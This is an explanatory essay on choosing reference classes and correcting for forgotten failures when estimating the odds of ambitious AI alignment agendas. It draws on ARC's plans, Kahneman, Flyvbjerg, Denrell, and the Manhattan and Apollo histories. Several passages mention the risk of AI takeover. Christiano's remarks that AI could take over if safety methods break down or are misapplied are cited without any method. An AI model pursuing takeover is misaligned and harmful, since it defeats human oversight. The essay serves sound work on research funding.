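# Choosing reference classes for alignment moonshots when failed programs are forgotten

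## Reference classes, base rates and the odds of an ambitious alignment program

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one, and its base rate is the share of those cases that had the outcome in question. If 3 of 60 comparable ventures worked, the base rate of success is 5%. Planners have used such comparisons to forecast the cost of roads and railways since the early 2000s. The method is harder to apply to research that attempts something nobody has done before, as some of the most ambitious AI safety research does.

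Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects and with humans still able to oversee them. This roughly follows the definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute. Much of the work is done in modest projects. The fund behind those 60 projects has raised £27 million, and OpenAI, one of the backers, says grants are usually £50,000 to £1 million.

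An agenda is a line of alignment research with its own goal and method. It is a moonshot if it probably will not work but would go far towards making advanced AI safe if it did. Paul Christiano, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), described one in 2026 in *Returning to ARC*. ARC wants to explain a neural network's behaviour from its inner workings, use the explanations to predict how the network will act in new situations, and then train networks against those predictions. Christiano thinks such explanations very likely exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is tractable. He puts ARC's overall chance of reaching its most ambitious goals at about 10%, and the work has to succeed before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete.

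### Why a funder needs the number

The expected value of a risky grant is its chance of success multiplied by the value of succeeding. Karnofsky (2016) used this idea to defend grants that will probably fail in *Hits-based giving*, written for the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He would consider a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths as promising as a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. He also suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails, because giving resembles venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. A funder who believes this can back work that is more than 90% likely to fail. Such a funder also shouldn't require strong evidence or expert agreement, since ideas that have them are usually already funded.

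Karnofsky's historical support is a handful of famous successes, including the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. He concedes in a footnote that the list may suffer from survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its successful members. A follow-up post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 for a study to find out whether it does.

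The expected-value argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on the probability. In *Cost-Effectiveness*, Coefficient Giving sets a bar of about 2,000x, meaning that a dollar of grant money should do at least as much good as giving $2,000 to people who earn $50,000 a year, or roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. A 10% chance of a 30,000x return clears the bar, since it is worth 3,000x. With the same payoff, a 1% chance is worth only 300x. A 0.1% chance is worth 30x, and the payoff would have to be 2,000,000x to meet the bar. The break-even chance for a 30,000x return is about one in fifteen, so a funder who estimates 10% when the true chance is 5% will approve a grant that falls below the bar. The bar is mainly for global health, where the grantmaker's methods are most developed, but the same arithmetic applies to alignment programs.

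Christiano thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If all of that reduction came from the 10% of cases in which ARC succeeds (he also counts some smaller paths to impact), success would have to lower the risk by about 4 percentage points. If the chance of success were 0.1% and everything else stayed the same, ARC's work would cut the risk from 20% to 19.996%. That might still be worth funding, given the stakes, but it is a hundredth of the benefit for the same money, and other safety projects could easily be a better use of that money.

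The 10% is Christiano's judgement about his own organisation. He has thought about the problem for a very long time and knows the plan better than any outsider, so his estimate deserves to be taken seriously, but that closeness is also a reason to want an outside opinion. Funders worry about their own judgement too. In *Hits-Based Giving*, a newer statement of the policy, Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic.

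### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel that was writing a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making. As Kahneman tells it in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the team had met every Friday for about a year and had written an outline and a couple of chapters when he asked everyone to write down privately how long the rest would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox realised that about 40% of the teams he could think of had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm and nobody ever used the textbook.

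Fox already knew the facts behind his pessimistic forecast when he wrote down his optimistic one, but he had not connected them to it. The optimistic forecast took what Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the inside view, which starts from the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the progress so far. The pessimistic forecast took the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out.

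The story is weak evidence, because the data were one man's recollections and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the outside view on this occasion a fluke. His more general argument for the method is that a well-chosen reference class gives a forecaster a rough starting estimate, which the details can then move up or down. Someone guessing the height of an unknown woman in New York should begin with the average for women in the city, and guess higher on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. For a research program, the equivalent of that average is a prior, the probability of success a forecaster assigns before weighing the program's details.

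Nobody on the textbook team was trying to mislead anyone, but forecasters sometimes are. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) sorts the causes of bad forecasts into honest mistakes, strategic manipulation and bad luck, and notes that promoters who compete for funds have reason to overstate benefits and understate costs. A forecast based on past outcomes gives some protection against both mistakes and manipulation because it does not depend on the promoter's estimate.

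### Reference class forecasting

The idea goes back to Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), and Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) sets it out in three steps. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members are comparable with the new project. The second step is to work out how outcomes were distributed across the class, which requires credible data on enough projects. The forecaster then places the new project in that distribution. In effect, this moves the planners' best guess towards the class average and widens their margin of error to match the spread of the class.

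Hydroelectric dams illustrate both the procedure and a difficulty with it. For a Canadian inquiry into the Muskrat Falls dam, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, gathered data on 274 dam projects from around the world, 77% of which went over budget. The median overrun was 32%, but a few extreme overruns, the worst of them 5,142%, raised the mean to 96%. A planner in Canada might prefer to use only Canadian dams, whose mean overrun was 41%. But there were only 19 of them, and the difference from the rest of the world is not statistically significant. The planner must therefore choose between a large class of doubtful relevance and a relevant class too small to trust, and no formula settles which is better.

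Choosing a reference class is harder for an alignment moonshot than for a building project. Flyvbjerg grants that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that the right class is harder to find when the technology is unfamiliar. This doesn't worry him much, because most building projects are new only to the people building them. An alignment moonshot is new to everybody, and people argue at length over which past efforts it resembles. Still, there is reason for suspicion when a planner claims that nothing like this has happened before. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, describe a strong tendency among decision makers to treat their problems as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. An alignment researcher who makes this claim may be right, but so many people have made it wrongly that it doesn't excuse anyone from looking for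 a reference class.

### From a count to a prior

Suppose the forecaster has settled on a class and counted it: *n* programs, of which *s* succeeded. Unlike a dam's overrun, the outcome here is a plain yes or no, so the distribution shrinks to a single share, *s*/*n*. With few cases that share behaves badly. Twenty programs without a success would give the next one a chance of zero, and twenty failures do not prove that a twenty-first attempt cannot work. The usual remedy is a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised, the rule of succession, which puts the chance for the next case at

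(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no successes in twenty, that is 1/22, or about 4.5%. One success in twenty gives 2/22, about 9%.

The rule assumes that every program in the class has the same unknown chance *p* of succeeding, and that the programs succeed or fail independently. Before looking at any cases, the forecaster treats all values of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes and *n* − *s* failures, the weight on each value is proportional to *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*), and the average of *p* under those weights is Laplace's fraction. An easier way to remember it, which Davidson explains in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, is that the forecaster adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real cases.

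Real programs differ in difficulty and borrow one another's ideas, contrary to the rule's assumptions, but its starting point is the most damaging assumption for moonshots. With no cases, the rule gives 1/2, and hardly anyone thinks that a moonshot picked at random has an even chance. Davidson found this problem when he applied the rule to the arrival of AI that can match people at virtually any cognitive task, counting each year of research as one trial. The rule implied a 50% chance of success in the field's first year and 91% within ten years. Counting in months instead of years raised the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the research had changed.

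Davidson replaced the even starting chance with a lower one, based on common sense and experience with other ambitious technologies. If the starting chance is 1/*N* and the forecaster counts one imaginary success, the estimate after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. If the starting chance is 1 in 100, twenty failures lower the estimate only to 1 in 120, about 0.8%. Laplace's rule gives a figure more than five times as high after the same twenty failures.

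Counting past failures is of limited help to a funder choosing between 10% and 0.1%. Under Laplace's rule, eight failures in a row bring the estimated chance of success down to 10%, but it takes 98 to reach 1% and 998 to reach 0.1%. Alignment is surely too young a field to have a thousand failed agendas. Anyone who offers 0.1% is therefore relying on a low starting assumption or a much larger and looser reference class, and should say which.

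### What counts as success

Before doing any of these calculations, the forecaster has to decide what counts toward *s*. In alignment, "success" can mean at least three different events, with very different odds.

One meaning of success is that an agenda meets its own goal. For ARC's most ambitious version, this means methods that find explanations automatically and efficiently, work on models trained on real-world data, and yield estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't. Christiano's 10% refers to this goal. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, a survey entry on the same agenda, gives a more modest one: predictions about a network's outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling. That goal is presumably more likely to be met, so a forecaster who used it would count more programs as successful.

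An agenda can miss its goal and still contribute to a solution, or reach its goal and turn out not to matter. Christiano sees ARC's work as a backup in case existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he thinks such a breakdown is 20–30% likely. If we put that chance at 25% and ARC's chance of success at 10%, and treat the two as independent, ARC supplies a needed backup in about 2.5% of cases. Christiano does not give this figure, and ARC's success might well help in the other cases too, but it shows that a program can be much more likely to succeed than to be decisive.

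Finally, the odds that the field as a whole solves alignment by some date can be far better than those of any single agenda. If sixty agendas each have a 1% chance of solving the problem alone, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. At 0.1% each it is about 6%, and at 10% each it is close to certain. Real agendas share assumptions and tend to fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds, but a person can still be pessimistic about every agenda and fairly hopeful about the field.

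This last event also needs careful wording. A reader of *Returning to ARC* objected that existing methods do not align even today's models, so it made no sense to talk about them scaling to superhuman ones. Christiano replied that by methods "breaking down" he meant only that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He added that he finds it fairly likely that existing methods could scale in principle and AI would still take over because developers applied them badly. On that view, "the field has methods that would work" and "advanced AI turns out safe" are separate events too.

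What a forecaster should count depends on the event being forecast. To estimate the odds that an agenda will achieve its own goal, the forecaster counts past programs and checks whether each did what it proposed. Estimating the odds that it will contribute to a later solution requires tracing which past programs did so, which is a matter of judgement even decades afterwards. For the odds that the field as a whole will succeed, the cases are entire problems, and the forecaster records how many years each stayed open. These counts are easy to mix up, and the resulting error is large. In the example of the sixty agendas, using the field's odds for a single agenda would overstate that agenda's odds by a factor of forty-five.

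## How failed programs drop out of the record

Suppose a hundred ambitious research programs start in the same decade and ten reach their goals. Thirty years later, a forecaster who wants a base rate tries to recall them, remembers about a dozen, and finds that most of those succeeded. People forgot the other programs one at a time, for ordinary reasons, and nearly all of the forgotten ones had failed.

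### From launch to memory

A successful program usually produces something people keep using, such as a drug or a machine, and its users have reason to mention where it came from. A failed program leaves much less behind. Hirshleifer and Plotkin (2021) give the example of start-ups in *Moonshots, investment booms, and selection bias in the transmission of cultural traits*. If 999 out of 1,000 start-ups fail and one grows as large as Google, people discuss the success everywhere, but hardly anyone notices or remembers each failure. Managers also have an incentive to disclose good news at once and delay bad news. A research leader whose money has run out may announce nothing, leaving a hopeful progress report as the program's last public trace.

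Other programs carry on in a different form. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, told Krakovsky (2004) that companies with a failing strategy either go out of business or change their approach, and in both cases information about the strategy becomes scarce. Research programs can change their approach too, and may take a new name. They can also merge. If five struggling projects join a sixth that later succeeds, anyone who looks back will probably find one success and no failures.

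Rewriting a program's goal afterwards turns a failure into a success instead of removing it from the record. The Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the whole human brain on a computer, could not easily have done this because its goal was so well known. It ended in 2023 after ten years and €1 billion. *The Science of Moonshots* (Mohsin, 2026) recounts that the project brought significant advances in neuroscience but missed its stated goal. If its founders had promised only to advance neuroscience, people would now count it as a success. A less famous program can make that change in its final report, and few readers will check the original proposal.

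Historians then have to work with the records that survive. A successful program often has an institution that can pay for an official history and keep the archive, while a failed one may have nobody to do either. Academic research does not reliably fill the gap. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* notes that most research on how ideas and practices spread pays little attention to how people abandon them, and that most empirical studies look at things that are or once were popular. When Denrell asked experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures as well as successes, some said no, because they were interested in success. Even some defence datasets leave out cancelled programs.

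Some failures stay famous. A Good Morning America feature on big science describes the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that was meant to surpass Europe's Large Hadron Collider and became an expensive failure, and the Human Genome Diversity Project, which collapsed when indigenous rights activists resisted it. The collider had a huge budget and the genome project had organised opponents. A failed grant of a few hundred thousand pounds usually has neither, and most alignment agendas are much closer to that size. A forecaster should therefore expect to have heard of a smaller share of failed alignment agendas than of failed big science projects.

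### The programs that come to mind

Mohsin's *The Science of Moonshots*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, is a good current example of which programs people remember. Mohsin suggests that a select few will probably "jump to mind", most notably Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project, all of which succeeded. The essay also discusses the failure of the Human Brain Project, and it came out of an event about why some ambitious efforts had failed. Mohsin wrote it to help people design better programs and doesn't offer these cases as a base rate, but a reader who treated them as one would get three successes out of four.

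Mohsin's explanation of the one failure also shows how hard it is to learn from so few cases. Mohsin reports that scientists criticised the Human Brain Project from the start because the technology it needed was not close to existing. But Mohsin also reports that many researchers made much the same complaint about the Human Genome Project, since the sequencing methods of the time could not scale to the whole genome, and it succeeded by developing better ones first. With one success and one failure that shared the weakness, nobody can tell how much a missing technology should lower the odds. Estimating that would take many more programs that started without the technology they needed, including the forgotten ones.

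The same names recur elsewhere. The White House's science policy report, *A New Golden Age* (2026), opens with letters that invoke polio, the Moon landings, the human genome, the Manhattan Project and Apollo. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that a national project to build human-level AI should be modelled on Apollo instead of the Manhattan Project. They are writing about how to organise such a project, and a successful program may be a reasonable model for that. But comparing two programs that both worked does little to help estimate the odds that a new one will.

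### The arithmetic of selective memory

The size of the distortion depends on how much better people remember successes than failures. Let *p* be the share of programs that succeed, *s* the share of successes that people remember and *f* the share of failures they remember. Out of *N* programs, people remember *N* × *p* × *s* successes and *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* failures. Dividing one by the other gives the remembered odds, meaning the number of remembered successes for each remembered failure:

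remembered odds = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *s* / *f*

The first fraction is the true odds, so selective memory multiplies them by *s*/*f*. In the example of the hundred programs, 10 succeed and 90 fail. If people remember 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures, they remember 9 successes and, on average, 4.5 failures. The remembered success rate is then 9 out of 13.5, or 67%, while the true rate is 10%.

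Only the ratio of *s* to *f* matters here. If people remembered 9% of successes and 0.5% of failures, they would have far fewer cases, but the remembered success rate would still be 67%. The table gives this rate for three true success rates and three values of the ratio.

| True success rate | *s*/*f* = 5 | *s*/*f* = 18 | *s*/*f* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 67% | 92% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 15% | 50% |
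| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 9.1% |

These ratios are only illustrations, and *s* and *f* would be very hard to measure well for research programs. But the range of ratios is wide enough to be worrying. If people remember successes a hundred times as well as failures, a class of programs that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will appear to succeed about 9% of the time, which is above the break-even chance of one in fifteen (about 7%) for a grant with a 30,000x payoff.

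Collecting more cases from memory doesn't help. Of a thousand programs with the same rates as in the first example, people would remember 90 successes and 45 failures. Laplace's rule of succession then gives an estimate of 91/137, or 66%. The larger sample makes the forecaster more confident in a figure that is still more than six times too high.

Failed programs that rewrite their goals inflate the apparent success rate further, and the formula does not account for them. Suppose 5 of the 90 failures in the first example change their stated goals and pass for successes, and people remember them as often as they remember real successes. The remembered successes rise to 13.5 and the remembered failures fall to 4.25, so the success rate appears to be 76%. A forecaster who knew *s* and *f* exactly could correct for forgetting but would still get 15% instead of 10%. Correcting the remaining error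 requires reading what each program promised at the beginning.

The lack of any record of a program's outcome can also be evidence that it failed. Under the same rates, a program chosen at random has a 1% chance of succeeding and being forgotten (10% × 10%), and an 85.5% chance of failing and being forgotten (90% × 95%). If a forecaster knows that a program started but finds no record of its outcome, the chance that it succeeded is about 1.2%. Hirshleifer and Plotkin make the same point with Sherlock Holmes's dog that did not bark. Most people can't use this evidence because they don't know the program existed.

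### What happens when people act on the visible record

Hirshleifer and Plotkin built a model of companies that decide one after another whether to adopt a risky project. The project is either good, succeeding with some probability above one half, or bad, failing with that same probability. Each company looks at how earlier adopters fared and adopts if the expected profit is positive. When companies can see every outcome, a bad project's failures accumulate until a company eventually rejects it. Later companies learn nothing new, so they reject it too.

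Companies in the model then miss some of the outcomes without realising it. They see each success with one probability and each failure with a lower one, and the ratio of the two plays the same part as *s*/*f*. Suppose a bad project succeeds 40% of the time, and companies see every success but only half of the failures. In 100 attempts, they see 40 successes and 30 failures, so the project appears to succeed more often than it fails. The boom may eventually collapse, but there is some chance that companies go on adopting the project forever.

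In this model, each outcome is either visible to every company or hidden from all of them. In practice people hear some things privately, but this is a reasonable first approximation for funders who rely on the same books and articles. If ten funders all think that moonshots often work because they learned it from the same famous cases, their agreement is little more evidence than one funder's opinion.

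### Why risky practices look good among survivors

Missing failures can distort both the base rate and the adjustments people usually make to it for the details of a case. For example, someone may raise their estimate too far because a new program resembles past successes. Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) argues that risky practices can appear to improve performance in a sample of survivors even when they are unrelated to performance in the full population.

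A later review, *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, restates the core of his model. Each firm's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *u* and variance *v*. A firm survives only if its performance is above a threshold *c*. An observer sees the survivors and works out their average performance. With σ for the standard deviation (the square root of *v*), that average is

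*u* + σ × φ(*a*) / (1 − Φ(*a*)), where *a* = (*c* − *u*) / σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve below *a*. The average rises with the variance even when *u* stays the same, because a more variable firm is more likely to do very well or very badly, and the observer never sees the firms that did very badly.

For example, suppose 100 cautious firms and 100 risky ones both have an average profit of £10 million, with standard deviations of £10 million and £30 million, and any firm that makes a loss closes. About 84 of the cautious firms survive, with an average profit of £12.9 million, and about 63 of the risky firms survive, with an average of £28 million. Taking risks added nothing to the average profit of the original 100 firms and more than doubled the number of closures, but anyone who studied only the survivors would conclude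 that it more than doubles profits.

Denrell applied this to particular habits of management. Firms that put all their resources in one place will look better than firms that diversify, and unreliable, uninformed practices will look better than reliable, informed ones. He told Krakovsky that the idea came to him in a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects most people doubted. Denrell thought a person would also need these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly." A funder who hears that a moonshot's leader is stubborn and persuasive should remember that many leaders of failed programs presumably were too.

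Denrell's argument is about average performance, though, which matters little to a moonshot funder looking for rare, enormous successes. Suppose that only a profit above £50 million counts as success. About 9% of the risky firms would reach it, compared with roughly 1 in 30,000 of the cautious ones. In that case risk does make success more likely, as the famous successes suggest. But they don't show how many risky firms failed for each one that succeeded, and the funder needs that figure to tell a 10% chance from a 0.1% chance.

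There is some evidence that admired companies owed a good deal to luck. *What business leaders can learn from challenging the notions of luck*, an article from Imperial College London, reports that of 50 companies praised in three bestselling business books, 16 had failed and 23 were underperforming within five years of publication. Only five of the other eleven had sustained any kind of excellence. If luck had lifted these companies to the top, we would expect them to fall back towards the average. They did worse than average, and one possible explanation is that the books had picked companies that took unusual risks. Long survival isn't a reliable sign of skill either. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found that in a simple model the average skill of survivors can rise at first and then fall as selection continues.

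### Do people correct for the missing cases?

None of this would matter much if people knew they were looking at a selected sample and allowed for it. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, tested whether they do in an experiment with a preregistered design and analysis. They recruited 1,650 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and told them that a "unicorn" is a start-up valued above $1 billion. They then randomly divided the participants into three groups. One saw five unicorns whose founders had graduated from college, the second saw five whose founders had dropped out, and the third saw no examples.

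The researchers showed the first two groups the same five companies, chosen because each had both a graduate and a dropout among its founders. One group saw the graduates and the other saw the dropouts. For Spotify, the first group saw Martin Lorentzon and the second saw Daniel Ek. Both groups also read that many unicorns had founders of the opposite kind, and they answered questions to confirm that they understood how one-sided the examples were before going on.

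Each participant then bet on one of two unnamed founders, a graduate or a dropout, and would win $1 if the chosen founder's company was a unicorn. The researchers told participants that both founders would come from a representative database that left out the examples. Following their registered plan, they excluded everyone who failed a question about the examples or did not acknowledge how the bet worked. That left 1,317 of the 1,650 participants (80%). The results for the full sample were similar, so the exclusions don't explain the findings.

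Of those who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts and 47% of those who had seen no examples. Everyone in the main analysis had acknowledged that the examples were selected, yet at least 78% of the people in each group that saw examples described themselves as "fairly confident" or better. Many also gave reasons of their own, such as that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative.

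Lifchits and colleagues regard this as a conservative test, because real success stories come with vivid detail and fewer warnings. But a choice between two options can exaggerate a small change of mind, as they concede, although the confidence ratings also moved a long way. The financial incentive was also weak, since each founder had a 1 in 500 chance of paying out, which made the bet worth about a fifth of a cent on average. More important here, the experiment measured which kind of founder people thought more likely to succeed, not how likely they thought success was. It therefore supports Denrell's worry about misleading features more directly than the worry about inflated base rates.

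Benjamin Enke studied the same error, which psychologists call selection neglect, in a more abstract setting. A participant and five computer players each received a signal, and the participant had to estimate a quantity that depended on the average of all six. An information source showed the participant only some of the signals. Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* reports that a substantial fraction of participants used the average of the signals they could see. According to Enke's 2017 draft, some people corrected fully for the selection, while many ignored it entirely.

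In one version of Enke's experiment, participants read a single sentence telling them to pay attention to the draws they had not seen. This hint halved the number of people who neglected selection, according to *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018). Lifchits and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, one on mutual fund advertisements, in which prompting people about unseen evidence reduced the bias.

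One likely reason the hint worked there, when the warnings in the experiment on founders did so little, is that Enke's participants had a definite calculation to correct. They knew there were six signals and could work out something about the missing ones. The participants who bet on founders knew their examples were one-sided but had no information about the companies they hadn't seen. The right response was to ignore the examples altogether, which people seem to find difficult. If this explanation is right, a general warning about survivorship bias will help a funder less than an estimate of how many similar programs started and how many of them nobody has heard from since.

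### What a sample of successes can still tell a forecaster

A forecaster who knows how likely people are to remember each kind of program can correct for the forgotten ones with inverse-probability weighting, which counts each remembered case as one divided by its chance of being remembered. In the example of the hundred programs, people remember 90% of successes and 5% of failures, so the 9 remembered successes count as 10 and the 4.5 remembered failures count as 90. This recovers the true success rate of 10%.

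The correction is accurate only if the rates are accurate. If people remember 5% of failures but the forecaster assumes 10%, the estimate would be 18%. If the forecaster assumes 2%, it would be 4.3%. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026), a theoretical study of people who learn from their predecessors' choices, finds that this kind of weighting can lead a group to the right answer in the long run. But it also finds that arbitrarily small errors about how the sample arose can make learning fail persistently. A forecaster who guesses the rates should therefore give a range of estimates.

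A sample that contains only successes can also be useful in a more limited way. Lifchits and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to show that programs with a given feature are more likely to succeed than programs without it if, and only if, the feature is more common among successes than among all programs. So a forecaster can learn something from successes alone, provided they are a representative sample of successes and the forecaster knows how common the feature is among all programs. Lists of famous programs are rarely representative, since people often choose the examples to fit a story.

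The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Lifchits and colleagues looked for the share of students who drop out of college and found an article reporting that 57% had not finished after six years, but only 33% had dropped out entirely. If 40% of successful founders were dropouts, dropping out would look like an advantage compared with the 33% figure and a handicap compared with the 57% figure. The share also varied from 43% at community colleges to 2% at Harvard, and founders are not a typical sample of students.

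Even when both conditions hold, a forecaster can learn from the successes only how much a feature should change a program's estimated chance of success. The forecaster still needs a base rate, which even a complete list of successes can't provide. Suppose that 60% of successful programs had a working prototype at the start, compared with 30% of all programs. A program with a prototype is then twice as likely to succeed as the average program. If 10% of all programs succeed, a program with a prototype has a 20% chance, and if 0.1% succeed, it has a 0.2% chance.

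Researchers who study rare events often use a case-control design, which deliberately overrepresents successes because they are scarce. The researcher takes many or all of the successes and a small random sample of the failures, then corrects for the unequal sampling. Lifchits and colleagues cite a 2001 paper in which Gary King and Langche Zeng showed that this can be more efficient than a plain random sample when an outcome is very rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 programs succeeded. A researcher could study all 10 successes and 50 of the 990 failures, and count each of the 50 as 19.8 programs. If 6 of the successes and 10 of the sampled failures had a prototype, then about 204 of the 1,000 programs had one, and 2.9% of those succeeded, compared with about 0.5% of the programs without a prototype.

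Sampling the failures saves a lot of work, because the researcher has to investigate only 60 programs instead of 1,000. But the sample must be random, and the few failures that people remember aren't, since they tend to be the expensive and controversial ones. The researcher also needs to know how many programs there were in total. Both requirements require a list of programs compiled without regard to how they ended.

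## What the Apollo and Manhattan successes can and cannot show

The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb and the Apollo program put people on the Moon, each within a decade of the decision to try. They are weak evidence about the odds of the next attempt because people picked them as examples after they had succeeded, often as proof that a determined effort can do what looks impossible.

Suppose 50 ambitious programs start, each with the same chance of success, and we are sure to hear about any that works. If that chance is 10%, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. If it is 50%, the probability is practically 100%. We would almost certainly hear a success story either way, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should raise the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 50.1% on hearing one.

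If the same person instead picks one of the 50 programs before anyone knows how it will turn out, and it works, the probability of the higher rate should rise from 50% to 83%, because success is five times as likely at that rate. The program and its history could be identical in the two cases, with the only difference being how the person came to look at it.

| Chance of success for each program | At least one success in 50 programs | At least one success in 5,000 programs | Success of one program picked in advance |
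|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 1% | 39% | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 99.3% | 0.1% |

A success picked with hindsight can still be evidence about the success rate if there were few attempts. Among 50 programs, at least one success is about twenty times as likely if the success rate is 10% as if it is 0.1%. Among 5,000, at least one success is nearly certain at either rate. Crash programs the size of Apollo are rare and hard to hide, so two successes are decent evidence that such programs succeed more than once in a thousand attempts. Research agendas that cost a few hundred thousand pounds are far more numerous, so one famous success among them would be much weaker evidence.

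These figures assume that programs succeed or fail independently. John McGowan, a physicist and software developer, argued on MathBlog in 2011 that attempts at breakthroughs are not independent. Before about 1890, for example, no engine was both light and powerful enough for flight, so nearly all would-be aviators were bound to fail, however many tried. Suppose all 50 programs need the same technology, and there is a 50% chance that it already exists. Each program has a 20% chance of success if it exists and no chance otherwise. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the probability of at least one success drops from 99.5% to 50%.

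In that case, a success is good evidence that the technology was ready, but that evidence applies only to programs that need the same technology. Nuclear physics was ready for a bomb in the early 1940s, but that is no reason to think the science behind an alignment agenda is ready now.

### What people expected at the time

Forecasts avoid hindsight bias, and several survive for the atomic bomb. In 1939 Henry Tizard, who advised the British government on air defence, put the odds against such a bomb at 100,000 to 1. The government still thought the danger serious enough to have his committee investigate it.

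In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated how much uranium a bomb would need if it contained only uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. Peierls had earlier calculated that a bomb of ordinary uranium would need tons, but the new figure was small enough that an aircraft could carry the weapon. The figure was too low because one of their inputs was about ten times too high, though later measurements still put the amount at only about eight kilograms. By the summer of 1941 a British committee saw a "reasonable chance" of a bomb before the end of the war, according to the *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (1945).

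American scientists were reaching similar conclusions. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton found "better than even chances" of a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, perhaps within 18 months. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* added that bombs were unlikely before 1945. This did not persuade Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the research. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that he wanted evidence that uranium would be useful if the United States soon went to war.

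The committee was far more confident by November. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that bringing enough uranium-235 together quickly would produce an immensely destructive explosion, and called this "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". The committee thought bombs might be available in three or four years with all possible effort, and the first test came three years and eight months later. Its cost estimate was much less accurate. It expected to spend $50–100 million on a plant to separate the uranium and about $30 million on everything else, but the whole project cost about $2 billion.

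None of these statements gives the odds that the Manhattan Project as a whole would succeed. Compton's "better than even" was about a chain reaction, and the near-certainty in November was about what uranium-235 would do once there was enough of it. The British judgement comes closest, but "reasonable chance" could mean 30% or 70%.

The starting date of the comparison matters even more. In about two years, informed opinion shifted from putting the odds at 100,000 to 1 against a bomb to giving it a reasonable chance, largely because two people had asked how much pure uranium-235 it would need. The Manhattan Project began in 1942, after that shift, and its backers did not think failure was likely. The stage that looked like a moonshot was the university research of 1939 to 1941, when British laboratories were working on contracts of a few thousand pounds. An alignment agenda whose central method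 may prove impossible is much closer to that stage, so a forecaster who compares it with the 1942 project leaves out the riskiest part.

The predictions about feasibility and timing came true, but that does not show that expert committees forecast this kind of thing well. We read these reports today because the bomb worked. To find out whether such confidence is usually justified, we would also need the confident reports that failed programs produced. The forecasters also had a stake in their conclusions. Compton and Ernest Lawrence both signed the November report, and according to the Nuclear Museum, Bush then appointed both of them as program chiefs.

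The contemporary evidence for Apollo is vaguer. *Success Factors in Human Space Programs* (Jones, 2015), which compares Apollo with later NASA programs, reports that the government considered several options and found a Moon landing technically feasible before President Kennedy announced it, but gives no probability. It also cites a poll in which all but three of 113 scientists saw no reason to rush a man to the Moon. They were judging whether the goal was worthwhile, though, and could have thought a landing quite likely while still considering it a waste of money.

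### The attempts that failed or stopped

Germany's wartime nuclear research was too limited to count as a failed Manhattan Project, which would make the record one success in two attempts. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* that the Germans only explored the question and never committed the people or money that building a bomb would have taken. Japan and the Soviet Union had no serious wartime program either. Britain had a promising one but could not match American resources, and it merged its effort with the American one in 1943.

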